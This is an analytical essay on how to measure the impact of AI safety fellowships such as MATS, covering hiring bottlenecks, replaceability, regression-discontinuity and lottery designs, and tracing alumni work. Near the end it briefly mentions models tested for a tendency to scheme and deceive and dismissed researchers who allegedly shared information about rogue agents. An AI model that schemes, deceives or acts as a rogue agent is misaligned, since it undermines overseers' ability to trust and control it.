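For MATS, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. He concluded that plenty of talented junior researchers were trying to enter the field, but organizations had too few senior researchers to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality drops. Organizations therefore hire people who need little supervision, and prefer those a trusted colleague has already worked with. Some larger organizations could have absorbed more staff, but their own headcount rules prevented it.

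Frontier labs are a special case. Teichman found that engineers who already work there fill many of the jobs building safety methods into products. The runner-up for such a job is an insider who knows the company's code. An alum with rare expertise, for instance in evaluating language models, has a better chance of getting a research post.

MATS chose the organizations based on its own understanding of the field, and Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. He did fewer interviews about governance, so his conclusions there are weaker. MATS also has an interest in the answer because it trains junior researchers, so its finding that they are plentiful is more believable than its finding that fellowships play a "crucial role" in hiring.

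BlueDot heard something similar from more than ten hiring managers. Its post *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that their main difficulty is finding people who can lead work independently and who care about the risks. The post also recommends BlueDot's own course.

Job advertisements support the same conclusion. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected 69 open roles from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organizations on June 17. Only 6 percent, or about four roles, were open to people early in their careers, while 46 percent had explicitly senior titles. Only 11 advertisements gave a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four.

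Eight organizations are a small sample, and many jobs never get advertised. A count on a single day also exaggerates the share of posts that are hard to fill. Suppose employers open one junior and one senior post every month, and take two weeks to fill the junior one and six months to fill the senior one. On a typical day, about 12 times as many senior posts as junior ones would be open. So the snapshot might mean that employers want far more senior people or that they struggle to find them. Either way, someone applying for a junior post probably has a lot of competition.

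### Which kinds of people are scarce

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* draws on five interviews with senior operations staff, conversations with others in the field, and the posts and documents Żurek could find in late April 2026 from roughly the previous three years. She agrees that research organizations lack senior people more than junior ones, and thinks research managers are particularly hard to find, even though a good one doesn't have to be a great researcher. Nearly half of the lab positions on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills, which few programs teach. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on grants for AI safety, and they are too busy to pursue every promising opportunity.

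She found that many research fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, despite huge numbers of applicants. Either the programs set the bar too high or good junior candidates are scarcer than the application figures suggest.

Żurek had been in the field for four months when she published the review, and she warns that it relies heavily on MATS and on Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. Teichman's report is one of her main sources on researchers, so agreement between the two is not much stronger evidence than Teichman's interviews alone. The best public survey she found on policy jobs was from 2023. She found no systematic data on whether the field is short of leaders.

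80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) adds detail on jobs outside research. Thirty-eight leaders of AI safety organizations said they had trouble finding great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. The write-up is a newsletter for job hunters, so it doesn't give how many leaders named each group.

Kairos has made the fullest case that generalists, such as program managers, operations staff and founders, are scarcer than researchers. It counted about 20 research fellowships, with 2,000 or more graduates a year in total, but only about seven programs for other kinds of work, with around 300. In its experience, a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a generalist vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five are competent, committed to the mission and familiar enough with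 AI safety.

Kairos based this on two years of running programs, its own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. It was also announcing a residency to train generalists, which gave it a reason to stress the shortage, and it didn't publish the vacancy data behind its comparison. Żurek's account is similar, though she suggests that many of the rejected applicants might be able to fill these jobs if they had the kind of development support that fellowships give researchers.

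Some readers doubt that suitable candidates are scarce. Żurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders (people who recruit and organize others to work on a problem) outside AI safety and effective altruism. When a reader questioned this, she replied that such people exist but are hard to find. A second reader wasn't convinced and pointed to the environmental, labor and social justice movements, which have been organizing people for decades. Another commenter, responding to *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, argued that organizations can't define what they need, so they write the wrong job requirements and screen for the wrong things.

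These objections matter for replaceability because the runner-up has to be someone the employer would hire. If a manager rejects a capable charity director because she has never heard of deceptive alignment, the post stays empty and looks like evidence of a shortage. That shortage may take little training to fix. Several leaders told 80,000 Hours that a BlueDot course or a fellowship can teach a skilled person enough about AI for jobs outside technical research, and BlueDot's strategy course takes 30 hours. Training an experienced manager for those 30 hours might add more than training another junior researcher for three months.

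A senior manager can also affect how many other people an organization hires. Żurek points out that a good head of operations may allow an organization to take on several more researchers. In the example above, the chain would then create new posts as well as fill existing ones.

### If AI does more of the junior work

Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years as AI systems took over more routine work. Some teams at frontier labs said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. They found that senior engineers got more out of AI coding tools because they could spot and correct bad designs, while junior engineers often accepted bad code that somebody then had to rewrite. Most of the technical organizations also expected people who can invent new lines of research to become more valuable.

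These are forecasts by people who know their own teams well, and they may be right. But MATS hadn't formally checked how well its previous report, from 2024, predicted hiring needs.

The broader labor market provides some evidence. HCAMag's *AI hiring surge forces employers to rethink workforce plans* (2026) reports a Stanford analysis of payroll data up to June 2026. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The researchers stressed that this doesn't prove AI was the cause, and an Australian government agency found no clear evidence that AI was reducing entry-level jobs there. Bank Underground's *Canaries in the column?* (2026) reports that growth in advertised vacancies in Britain was weaker in occupations more exposed to AI, with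 a rank correlation of −0.70 across 26 occupations. Because this analysis compares occupations, it can't show whether junior staff lost more than senior staff.

None of this research is about AI safety, where hiring depends heavily on donors and a few labs. Still, with automation, the runner-up for a junior post could be an AI agent supervised by a senior researcher. If the agent could do most of the junior's work, placing the junior would add little even if no other human had applied. But employers that stop hiring juniors may run out of senior researchers. A program that gave beginners the experience they could no longer get at work might then be very useful, if people are still doing the research when those beginners are ready.

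### Programs as a screening service

The argument so far leaves out the work of finding the runner-up. Somebody has to read the applications, mark the work tests and hold the interviews. Suppose the alum is no better than the runner-up, but a reference from her mentor saves the team 80 hours of this work. If senior researchers would have spent those hours on hiring, the program has given them more time to supervise people, which Teichman found to be in short supply.

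He also found that employers value fellowships because somebody has watched the candidate work for months. They put much more trust in an assessment from a researcher they know than in an ordinary academic reference, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Programs could help by giving every fellow a structured evaluation from her mentor.

A fellowship is an expensive way to assess someone, though. At MATS's current rates, ten weeks of stipend and computing cost about $30,000 per fellow, not counting housing, staff or the mentor's time. Some of Teichman's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which could screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Other employers said that even three months was often too short to tell whether someone could work independently. Longer fellowships therefore have to be justified partly by the research and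 training they provide.

If an employer considers only applicants who have done a fellowship, screening can also shut out an equally good applicant who hasn't. Żurek thinks this already happens to generalists, who are unlikely to get into a research fellowship and often have to rely on personal connections instead. The employer still saves time, but the alum who gets the job succeeds partly because the outsider was excluded.

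### Alumni who create posts

An alum who starts an organization creates her own post, and perhaps a dozen more, instead of taking one from someone else. MATS reports that 10 percent of its alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organizations, so a calculation based only on alumni who take existing jobs would undervalue its program.

But the new organization may take the people and money for those posts from other organizations. If a donor gives it enough to hire ten people, and would otherwise have paid for eight at an existing nonprofit, the founder has added two posts. If she hires three of that nonprofit's senior researchers, she may also leave its junior researchers without supervisors. Her contribution is larger when donors have money they can't find good uses for, or when she hires people from outside the field.

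Founders can be replaceable too, since someone else may have been about to start the same organization. Żurek guesses that new AI safety organizations number in the low tens each year and that perhaps only a few have much effect. She found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders, though she suspects it could use more.

### When a small gap in quality matters a lot

In the example, the alum's impact was 10 and the runner-up's was 8. If impact is heavy-tailed, as many in the field expect, the real numbers could be 500 and 5, and calling the two candidates "about equally good" would be a serious mistake.

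The employer usually can't tell in advance which candidates will be exceptional. Suppose 2 percent of qualified candidates would produce 500 units and the rest would produce 5, so that the average candidate would produce about 15. If the alum and the runner-up each have a 2 percent chance of being exceptional, the expected gap between them is zero, even if one of them later turns out to be exceptional. A program that says nobody could have replaced its most famous alum is therefore judging with hindsight.

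If the program had raised the alum's chance from 2 to 4 percent, however, her expected output would be about 25, and the gap would be 10. That benefit is big, even though no interviewer could detect the difference in chance. This is a good reason not to dismiss a program just because its graduates look much like the other finalists. The example isn't evidence that any program achieves such an increase, and showing one would take data on thousands of people.

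### Asking the employers

When programs study replaceability at all, they mostly ask their alumni, who never met the other finalists. The headhunting service at 80,000 Hours has come closer to asking the right question. It sends hiring managers lists of promising candidates, so it has reason to check whether the managers already knew them.

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) counted 15 cases so far that year in which an employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering and who hadn't applied by another route. The review describes these as roles that probably wouldn't have been filled otherwise. Its evidence suggests only that these 15 people wouldn't have got the jobs without the headhunting service, since the employer might have hired the next person on its own list. The organization acknowledges that it is hard to be sure what would have happened without its headhunting.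 It had run 491 searches since 2023 and knew of 24 placements in which they had made some difference, though employers may not have told it about every hire.

Later figures from the same service suggest that employers often have other candidates. The service helped place more than 40 people between the start of 2025 and August 2026, and its database holds more than 16,000 candidates. But De Santis (2026) writes in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that roughly half the people hired for the roles it searched for were never in that database. A training program that knew only its own alumni would likewise underestimate how easily an employer could find somebody else.

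Employers will sometimes answer questions about this. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organizations about its job board for its *Half-year update* (2026). At the 45 that gave usable answers, about 21 percent of the top candidates had come from the board. A fellowship could ask the same employers what share of their finalists were its alumni, and how good the best other finalist was.

The most useful time to ask a hiring manager who else could have filled the post is when she makes the offer. She could name the person she would have hired if the alum hadn't applied, or say that she would have hired nobody, and estimate how much worse off the team would be without the alum. A year later she would have reasons to defend her choice and might not remember the runner-up clearly. Even on the day of the offer, she can only guess how either candidate will do. Some first choices turn down their offers, so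 employers could also compare the performance of the second choices they hire with that of first choices in similar jobs.

Vacancy records would help check what managers say. An alum who took a post that had been open for nine months was probably hard to replace, while one chosen from five acceptable finalists after three weeks probably wasn't. Even if someone else could have filled the post, finding that person might have taken six months longer, in which case the alum also contributes the work that nobody would have done in those months.

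A long vacancy can also come from a slow hiring process, or from a manager who would rather wait than take a risk. Similarly, a lab that advertises for a research engineer every month may be failing to fill one post, or filling a new one each time. Researchers would need to ask what happened after each round and why the employer turned down the finalists. If the usual reason was a lack of money or supervisors, another cohort of junior fellows would do little to help.

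## Comparing accepted applicants with those who just missed

A fellowship that turns away most of its applicants has a list of people who resemble its fellows but didn't attend. Looking up what they did next would give some idea of what the fellows would have done without the program. Thomas-Walters audited 17 programs for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, and none had published this or any other kind of comparison.

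| What the program has published | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures that it chose before a cohort ran | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its main figure | 2 |

Thomas-Walters was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs. She used AI to find the figures, then checked each one against the program's own page. People from MATS and ML4Good replied in the comments, and none of them disputed her count of zero comparison groups among the 17 programs. ML4Good, which wasn't one of the 17, said it would aim to follow up with rejected applicants from its next cohort.

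She did overstate the case when she wrote in the audit that all 17 programs reject a large majority of their applicants and so each have a comparison group. BlueDot's 2022 course accepted three in four, and a commenter who has rated hundreds of applications for ML4Good and similar programs said that some admit everyone who meets a fixed standard, even if that leaves places empty. Still, the selective paid fellowships reject at least nine in ten, so they have plenty of near-miss applicants, whom they rated just below those they accepted.

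### How a regression discontinuity works

Thomas-Walters proposes estimating a program's effect with a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. An applicant accepted with a score of 70 is probably much like one rejected with a 69, so if the two groups' careers later diverge, the program is the likely reason. Comparing everyone accepted with everyone rejected would be misleading, because the accepted group was stronger to begin with.

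The researchers first decide what counts as success. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure. The researchers should post their choice publicly, with a date, before they look up any applicants.

Next, they collect the applicants' scores and the cutoff for each round. They need the scores as reviewers first entered them, since a reviewer may have raised a score later to get a favored applicant in.

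Researchers then find out what people on both sides of the cutoff are doing. A survey is risky because rejected applicants have less reason to reply. *Survey Non-Response Bias in the Evaluation of the Ready to Work Partnership* (Klerman and Herr, 2022) explains that an evaluation of these American job training grants avoided this problem for its main outcomes by taking earnings and employment from administrative records, which covered almost everyone in the study. AI safety has no such records, so researchers would have to rely on public profiles, which are often incomplete. They should search equally hard for both groups and report how many people they couldn't find in each. It would also help if the person judging the profiles didn't know who got in, though someone else would first have to remove any mention of the fellowship.

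The fourth step is to estimate the jump at the cutoff. Suppose a program admits everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100, and the same number of people fall into each of these bands:

| Score | Admitted | In AI safety after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 | No | 40% |
| 60–70 | No | 50% |
| 70–80 | Yes | 75% |
| 80–90 | Yes | 85% |

The share in the field rises by 10 percentage points from one band to the next among both the rejected and the accepted, but by 25 between the second and third bands. People with higher scores do better anyway, so 10 of those 25 points would be there without the program, and the program's effect at the cutoff is 15 points. Comparing all the accepted with all the rejected would give 35 points (80 against 45). Comparing only the two middle bands would still give 25, because a ten-point score band is too wide for the people in it to be alike.

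The same example as an equation, in percentages, is:

share in the field = 55 + (score − 70) + 15 × admitted

Here "admitted" is 1 for people who got in and 0 for people who didn't. Researchers estimate the numbers in the equation from real data. They usually let the slope differ on either side of the cutoff and give more weight to people near it.

Finally, researchers look for signs that someone manipulated the scores. If the cutoff is 70 and reviewers pushed their favorites over it, there would be suspiciously few 69s and too many 70s. Researchers can also check for a jump at the cutoff in something the program couldn't have affected, such as the number of papers people had published before applying. If there is a jump, the two groups weren't alike to begin with.

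The comparison works even if the score measures talent poorly, as long as the score decides who gets in and nobody can control it precisely. A noisy score makes people on either side of the cutoff more alike. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. His average rating on a ten-point scale barely changed, but individual ratings often moved by a point or more (the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points). Of the two who turned out strongest, he had first rated one "somewhat above average" and the other "below average".

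A commenter with technical hiring experience warned that panel members can use the same label for different qualities, and that new members change what a score means. This would make scores from different rounds harder to combine, though it wouldn't ruin a study of one round. As a quick test, he suggested checking how far apart two reviewers' scores for the same application are.

### When mentors choose their own fellows

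At many research fellowships, no single score decides who gets in. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), the unsigned analysis that also mentions the 2025 alumni survey, describes how MATS chose its summer 2026 cohort, though it isn't on the program's own website and isn't always consistent. About 2,200 people applied. A language model graded their materials, and roughly the top 600 went on to apply to particular mentors or teams, which MATS calls streams. Each stream ranked its own applicants. MATS then made about 120 offers and waitlisted 63 more people.

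The central score predicted offers poorly at that last stage. *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, part of the same analysis, divides 575 applicants for technical research into tenths by score. Offers went to 19.0 percent of the lowest tenth, 1.6 percent of the fourth-lowest and 37.9 percent of the highest. There was no score at which the offer rate jumped from zero to 100 percent.

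The score did have a real cutoff, which decided who reached the streams, but crossing it seems to have made little difference to an applicant's chance of a place. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the ordinary way. Suppose that passing the cutoff raised someone's chance of a place from 0 to 5 percent, and that MATS made its fellows 20 percentage points more likely to work in AI safety. The share working in AI safety would then differ by only 1 percentage point between applicants just above and just below the cutoff, which is far too little to detect.

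MATS also made exceptions. Streams ranked 8 of the 14 trainees of one mentor with a separate selection process, though all 14 had failed the central stage. Researchers can account for some exceptions by dividing the jump in outcomes at the cutoff by the jump in participation. If people just above the cutoff are 75 percentage points more likely to do the program and 15 points more likely to work in the field, the estimated effect is 20 points (15 divided by 0.75) for those whose participation depended on the cutoff. But when the jump in participation is small, a little noise in the outcomes can change the estimate a lot.

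The streams' own rankings provide better cutoffs. A researcher could compare the last person offered a place in each stream with the first who wasn't, then average the results over all the streams. MATS has around 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so this would mean dozens of small comparisons instead of one large one. Many mentors take only one or two people, and a mentor's first choice may be much better than her second. Some applicants who narrowly missed a place with one mentor would also have got a place with another mentor.

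Applicants who decline their offers can bias the comparison more subtly. When an applicant turns down a place in the program because they have taken a job at a lab, the next person on the list moves up. If the study counted only people who attended, it would drop a successful person from the accepted group for a reason unrelated to the program. It should therefore group applicants by who received the original offers, regardless of who attended.

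### How many applicants a study needs

Suppose that 80 percent of accepted applicants end up working in AI safety, and that 60 percent of near-miss applicants do. A study of a few dozen people could easily miss this difference by bad luck. The usual standard is to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (called 80 percent power) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a simple comparison of two groups, the number needed in each is:

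n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4] ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 79

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the power. The part in square brackets measures how much outcomes vary within the two groups.

A regression discontinuity needs more people than a randomized trial because it has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of the score, and the people with higher scores are the ones who got in. If r is the correlation between score and admission, the number of people needed is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − r²). In 1972 the economist Arthur Goldberger calculated that this factor is about 2.75 when scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff is in the middle. It is 4 when scores are evenly spread. Scores in a narrow band around a cutoff are spread fairly evenly, so 4 is the safer number to plan with.

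| Design | People in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 79 | 158 |
| Discontinuity, bell-curve scores | About 217 | About 434 |
| Discontinuity, evenly spread scores | 316 | 632 |

LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA takes 30. To reach 316 accepted applicants, ARENA would need 11 cohorts and LASR more than 20, even if all their fellows had been close to the cutoff. The audit lists 60 fellows per MATS cohort, but MATS made 120 offers in summer 2026. At that size, it would need three cohorts, or six if only half of each cohort was near the cutoff. Six cohorts would take two years of admissions.

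A smaller effect is much harder to detect. If the program raised the share in the field from 60 to 70 percent, a simple comparison would need about 350 people in each group and a discontinuity design about 1,400. Nobody knows how large an effect to expect, but 10 percentage points may be more realistic than 20 for a fellowship that picks people who are already committed.

Thomas-Walters therefore recommends that programs pool their data. Researchers would convert each applicant's score to a distance from that program's cutoff, so that they could analyze near-misses at ARENA and LASR together. The result would be an average across programs, which could hide that one fellowship helps a lot and another doesn't help. People also apply to several programs, so the same person might appear in the data as rejected by ARENA and accepted by MATS. The analysis would have to count them as one person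 with two decisions.

If programs won't pool, she would settle for a simple comparison of accepted applicants and near-misses. MATS could compare its 63 waitlisted applicants with the 63 it accepted most narrowly. This could detect a difference as small as about 22 points, or about 16 with two such cohorts. The comparison would have some bias in the program's favor, since the accepted applicants would still be slightly stronger.

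A small study can also mislead people who read only its conclusion. With 63 applicants in each group and a true effect of 10 points, it would fail to reach statistical significance almost four times in five, and someone would probably claim that the program doesn't work. A commenter on the audit pointed out that a nonsignificant result doesn't show that. The study should report its estimate with a margin of error, here about 17 points either way, so readers can see how little it rules out.

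### What similar studies have found

The closest precedent is a study of Dutch research grants for recent PhD graduates by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), who had every applicant's review scores. Over the next eight years, applicants just above the funding line received more than twice as much research money as those just below it, a difference of about €180,000. The study found no sign that the work paid for by the first grant explained the winners' later success. Part of the gap arose because applicants who missed out applied for later grants less often.

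This finding affects how to interpret any study of near-misses. The method compares acceptance with rejection, but a donor may want to compare the program's existence with its absence. If a rejection from MATS discourages someone who would otherwise have kept applying for jobs, the gap in outcomes at the cutoff includes both the harm to her and the benefit to the fellow, so the study would make the program look better than it is.

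Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018) applied the method to Start-Up Chile, a government program that gave new companies about $40,000 and shared office space. Judges scored the applications, and roughly the top 100 in each round got in. The researchers found no evidence that companies just above that cutoff did better than those just below it. Participants could then compete for a second stage with training and mentoring, which also had a cutoff, and the winners of that stage did significantly better. Comparing results at the two cutoffs showed which part of the program was useful, which a placement rate can't show. MATS also has a second selection, for its extension phase, but with only 36 fellows in the 2024 round, it would take many rounds to learn anything from it.

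Thomas-Walters found one comparison she considered similar among people close to the AI safety field. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) surveyed people who did and didn't attend effective altruism conferences, and compared how much each group changed. Comparing changes removes differences that were there at the start, but it assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the conference. Someone who signs up for a conference may already be moving toward a new career. The conferences' admissions process could have provided a comparison group of applicants who just missed, but the study didn't use it.

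Future Academy, which was not among the audit's 17 programs, did follow up with applicants it rejected. It was a free six-month program in 2022–23 for students and young professionals who were mostly new to effective altruism, and AI was one of its subjects. According to Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective*, staff surveyed the top 30 rejected applicants who weren't already deeply involved in effective altruism, offering a $20 gift card for replying. Fourteen replied, and four of them had done something similar instead.

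Staff scored the expected value of each person's career, on a scale where a 10 meant a junior job, or something close to it, in a field they considered a priority. They report that the rejected group's total was about 40 percent lower than the fellows'. However, the fellows' total covers 25 people, while staff scaled the rejected group's total to match 21, so the gap per person is about a third. If one more of the 14 rejected applicants had scored 10 instead of 0, that gap would shrink to around 12 percent. Staff knew who had been a fellow when they gave the scores, had much less information about the rejected applicants, and assumed that ten of the 14 were 0s or 1s. Impact Academy admits that the comparison was "obviously biased" and says it would have liked to outsource it.

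The survey's most useful result may be that 92 percent of fellows said they had changed their careers in ways they expected to do more good, but so did 71 percent of rejected applicants. If Impact Academy had asked only its fellows, as most programs do, it could have claimed credit for the full 92 percent. The comparison suggests that its effect was closer to 21 percentage points, though even that estimate is little better than a guess because one group had only 14 people.

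### A lottery for the last places

A program could avoid most of the statistical difficulties by drawing lots for some of its places. Suppose a program with 120 places gives 100 to its top choices and draws lots for the last 20 among the next 40 applicants. The 20 winners and 20 losers differ only by chance, so researchers can compare them directly. They would need about 79 people in each group instead of 316, which would take four rounds. The World Bank's *Decoding Bootcamps* has already used a randomized trial to evaluate short technical courses, in this case coding bootcamps in Medellín, Colombia.

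Ryan Kidd of MATS, who replied to the audit in the comments, opposed randomizing admissions. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so he thinks every cohort matters and that slightly worse fellows could do great harm, especially by wasting the best mentors' time. He also described the mentors as the program's main client. They volunteer and choose whom to take, and MATS cannot make them work with someone they don't want.

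A small lottery would reduce output less than this suggests. If the stronger 20 of those 40 applicants would do 8 percent more useful work than the other 20, drawing at random would lower the output of those 20 places by about 4 percent, and of the whole cohort by well under 1 percent. The objection about mentors is more serious. To address it, the program could ask each mentor to name two applicants she would be equally happy to take, then toss a coin to choose between them. Mentors with a clear favorite would not take part, so the study would cover only the close calls.

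Commenters also argued over whether a lottery is fair. Critics thought it harsh to reject an excellent applicant by chance at a critical point in her career. A defender replied that the ranking among good applicants is mostly noise, and that explaining the rules in advance is more honest than pretending to know the order. He suggested giving applicants who lost a certificate saying they had reached the final draw. But this would give them some of the program's credential, so the study would underestimate how much the credential helps.

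Another commenter proposed assigning applicants at random to one program or another. Nobody would have to be turned away for the study, but it would show only which program was better, not whether either was useful.

### The argument over whether to run one

The ML4Good commenter argued that even a study that only looks back at old applications would miss most of what matters. In his experience, the top three people in a cohort of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and no near-miss applicant resembles those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are the most likely to enter the field on their own, so the program may make the biggest difference for applicants near the cutoff.

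Her answer is plausible for entry into the field. It is weaker for what people do afterward, because a star applicant who would certainly have got a job anyway might found an organization only because of meeting a co-founder at the fellowship. A discontinuity study can't settle this, and Thomas-Walters accepts that it isn't the best guide to whether a program should exist. But she is right that it suits decisions about size, such as whether to take 70 people instead of 60. Donors are paying for this kind of growth, so they need to know the effect on the last few people admitted.

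Kidd also objected that the results would come too late. That is a fair objection to a lottery that hasn't started, but a study of people who applied in 2023 or 2024 could begin now. It would describe the program before MATS introduced central scoring, but so do the alumni surveys MATS now quotes. Thomas-Walters also suggested measuring the time to a first job, which researchers could compare between fellows and near-misses even if everyone eventually got one.

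Rejected applicants often apply again, and some go to rival fellowships. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 had applied before. If 30 percent of near-misses later did something as good as the program, a true effect of 20 points would appear as 14, and detecting it would take about twice as many people. As in the earlier example with rival fellowships, the 14-point figure is still the right one for a donor deciding whether to drop a single program.

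A commenter with a background in global health thought a retrospective study was too easy to rig, because a program could run the analysis privately and share its data only if it liked the result. He preferred a randomized trial, but he also recommended publicly registering the outcomes and method in advance. Registration would work best if several programs promised their scores to an outside team before anyone had looked at the results.

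Applicants gave their information to get into a program and never agreed to let researchers study their careers. Thomas-Walters says a program would need either fresh consent or a documented assessment that it has a legitimate interest in using the data, and that researchers should work with coded records and not report on individuals. Asking for consent years later can skew the sample, because people who have left the field or resent being turned down are more likely to ignore the request. A checkbox on the application form would avoid this problem for future rounds, as long as applicants trust that ticking it doesn't affect their chances.

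Kidd defended the current position differently, saying that good evaluations exist but aren't public. He said that the funder Coefficient Giving had carried out several very detailed investigations of MATS's impact. He suspected that its grantmakers could judge AI safety work better than an independent evaluator without their technical knowledge, though he would prefer a capable independent team to either. His point about expertise is reasonable, since an outsider could count a job on a capabilities team as a success. But an evaluator doesn't need a grantmaker's knowledge to find out whether someone has a full-time safety job, and a funder that has already backed a program has a reason to think well of it.

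The public case from Coefficient Giving's staff has less evidence behind it. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the team that makes these grants, relies on first-principles arguments, the team's own surveys and conversations with people working on AI risk. Hazell (2025), who also worked for the funder then, wrote in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* that he had been surprised by how good the return was after "digging into the numbers". His surprise is some evidence, because he had access to more data than outsiders do. But people who already work on AI risk can't say what they would have done without the programs. The investigations of MATS are also private, so outsiders can't check whether they included any rejected applicants.

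Another commenter asked Coefficient Giving to publish at least its internal analyses of grants above $10 million. The funder has said it is considering a project to set clearer standards for how the career programs it funds track outcomes. It could start by asking each program to keep its scores, cutoffs and rankings from every round, and to add the consent checkbox to its next application form.

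## Tracing what alumni did after they moved

A study of near-miss applicants could show that a fellowship gets more people into AI safety jobs, but not what alumni did in those jobs, which donors also want to know. Finding that out requires following individual people through the organizations they joined, with less evidence available at each step.

### Why the trail fades

Suppose a fellowship wants to report that one of its alumni, the engineer from the earlier example, delayed a release. Her test results and the minutes of the decisive meeting are in the lab's internal files, and her contract probably forbids her from describing either. Eight people may have attended, each with a different memory of what persuaded the managers.

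Outside evaluators publish more than lab staff do, but they also sign agreements that can limit what they say. METR (2026) disclosed that it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Readers can't compare the post with the draft, so they can't tell whether OpenAI changed anything.

Lab employees also have recent reasons to be careful. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the ostensible reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right to dismiss them, their former colleagues will probably be more reluctant to tell a stranger why a launch was delayed.

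Effects can also take years to appear. Marius Hobbhahn did MATS in the winter of 2022–23 and then started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In November 2026, more than three years later, OpenAI agreed to let a team from Apollo work inside the company. A survey 12 months after the program would have recorded him as the head of a small, new organization.

The hardest obstacle is that nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. If an alum's work lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 10 percent to 9 percent, then in 90 out of 100 possible histories it wouldn't have happened anyway, and in nine it happens despite her work. Her work prevents it in only one, and the people living in that history can't tell. An evaluator therefore has to look for intermediate results, such as a new test or a changed rule, and argue separately that they reduce the risk.

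### The traces that remain

Published papers are the easiest record of alumni's later work to collect. A 2026 study used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) since 2019, and counted 2,328 as AI safety papers. It then searched their full texts for mentions of safety organizations, training programs and funders.

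When the study assigned each paper to one main organization, MATS had the most papers, 48, ahead of the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When it counted every organization that any author belonged to, the labs were well ahead, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

The rules explain much of the difference. A company counted as the main organization only if its own authors led the paper, while a fellowship could count as the host even if it appeared only in the acknowledgments. If a MATS fellow leads a paper with a mentor from Google DeepMind, the paper counts only for MATS in the first ranking and for both organizations in the second. Both approaches are reasonable, since the fellow probably did most of the work and the mentor may have supplied the idea. But MATS could cite the first ranking to show that it leads the field, and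 a skeptic could cite the second to show that the labs do. Even in the first ranking, MATS has only about 2 percent of the safety papers.

Neither ranking shows what alumni did later. If the same fellow joins Anthropic and publishes from there without mentioning MATS, her new paper adds nothing to the program's total. Tracing her work would require matching alumni names against the author lists of papers, year by year. That would still miss a lot, because the study covered only main conference papers, not workshop papers, preprints or blog posts. It found just 34 papers on scheming and deception, Apollo's specialty.

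Another trace is the system card, a report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, which often lists outside testers. Some developers also described their outside testing in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). One said that METR had tested its models for autonomy, Pattern Labs for cybersecurity skills, and Apollo for a tendency to scheme and deceive. Such a list is good evidence that the testing happened, but it doesn't show which of the tester's employees did the work or whether the developer would have released the model regardless of the results.

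Policy documents are more useful when an earlier version survives, because a reader can see what changed and what somebody failed to get. In November 2026, OpenAI noted that its agreed assessment with METR was narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behavior METR had proposed. METR had also asked to study incidents inside the company. If a METR researcher had come from a training program, comparing the proposal with the agreement would show roughly the limits of her influence.

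Public testimony can add information that the companies haven't published, but only if the witness knows it. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, lawmakers questioned company representatives and former lab employees. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that they asked Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, about researchers the company had dismissed for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. She answered that she hadn't been involved in the decision and didn't know whether that was the reason. This may well be true, so her testimony can't settle why the researchers were dismissed.

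The best source would be a colleague who saw the decision and has no stake in who gets the credit, but few people qualify. Current employees have reason to protect the company, and dismissed ones may have a grievance. A researcher could look for people who left a lab on good terms and no longer work in AI, then interview them separately. She should ask how the company came to adopt a test before she mentions the alum who may have inspired it, because a few people who name the same person unprompted are better evidence than many who agree when she suggests the name.

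### From MATS to Apollo Research

Hobbhahn's career has left unusually many of these traces. A supporter of MATS could argue that the program led to the founding of Apollo, that Apollo built tests for deception, that the tests led to a joint study with OpenAI, and that the study changed what OpenAI does.

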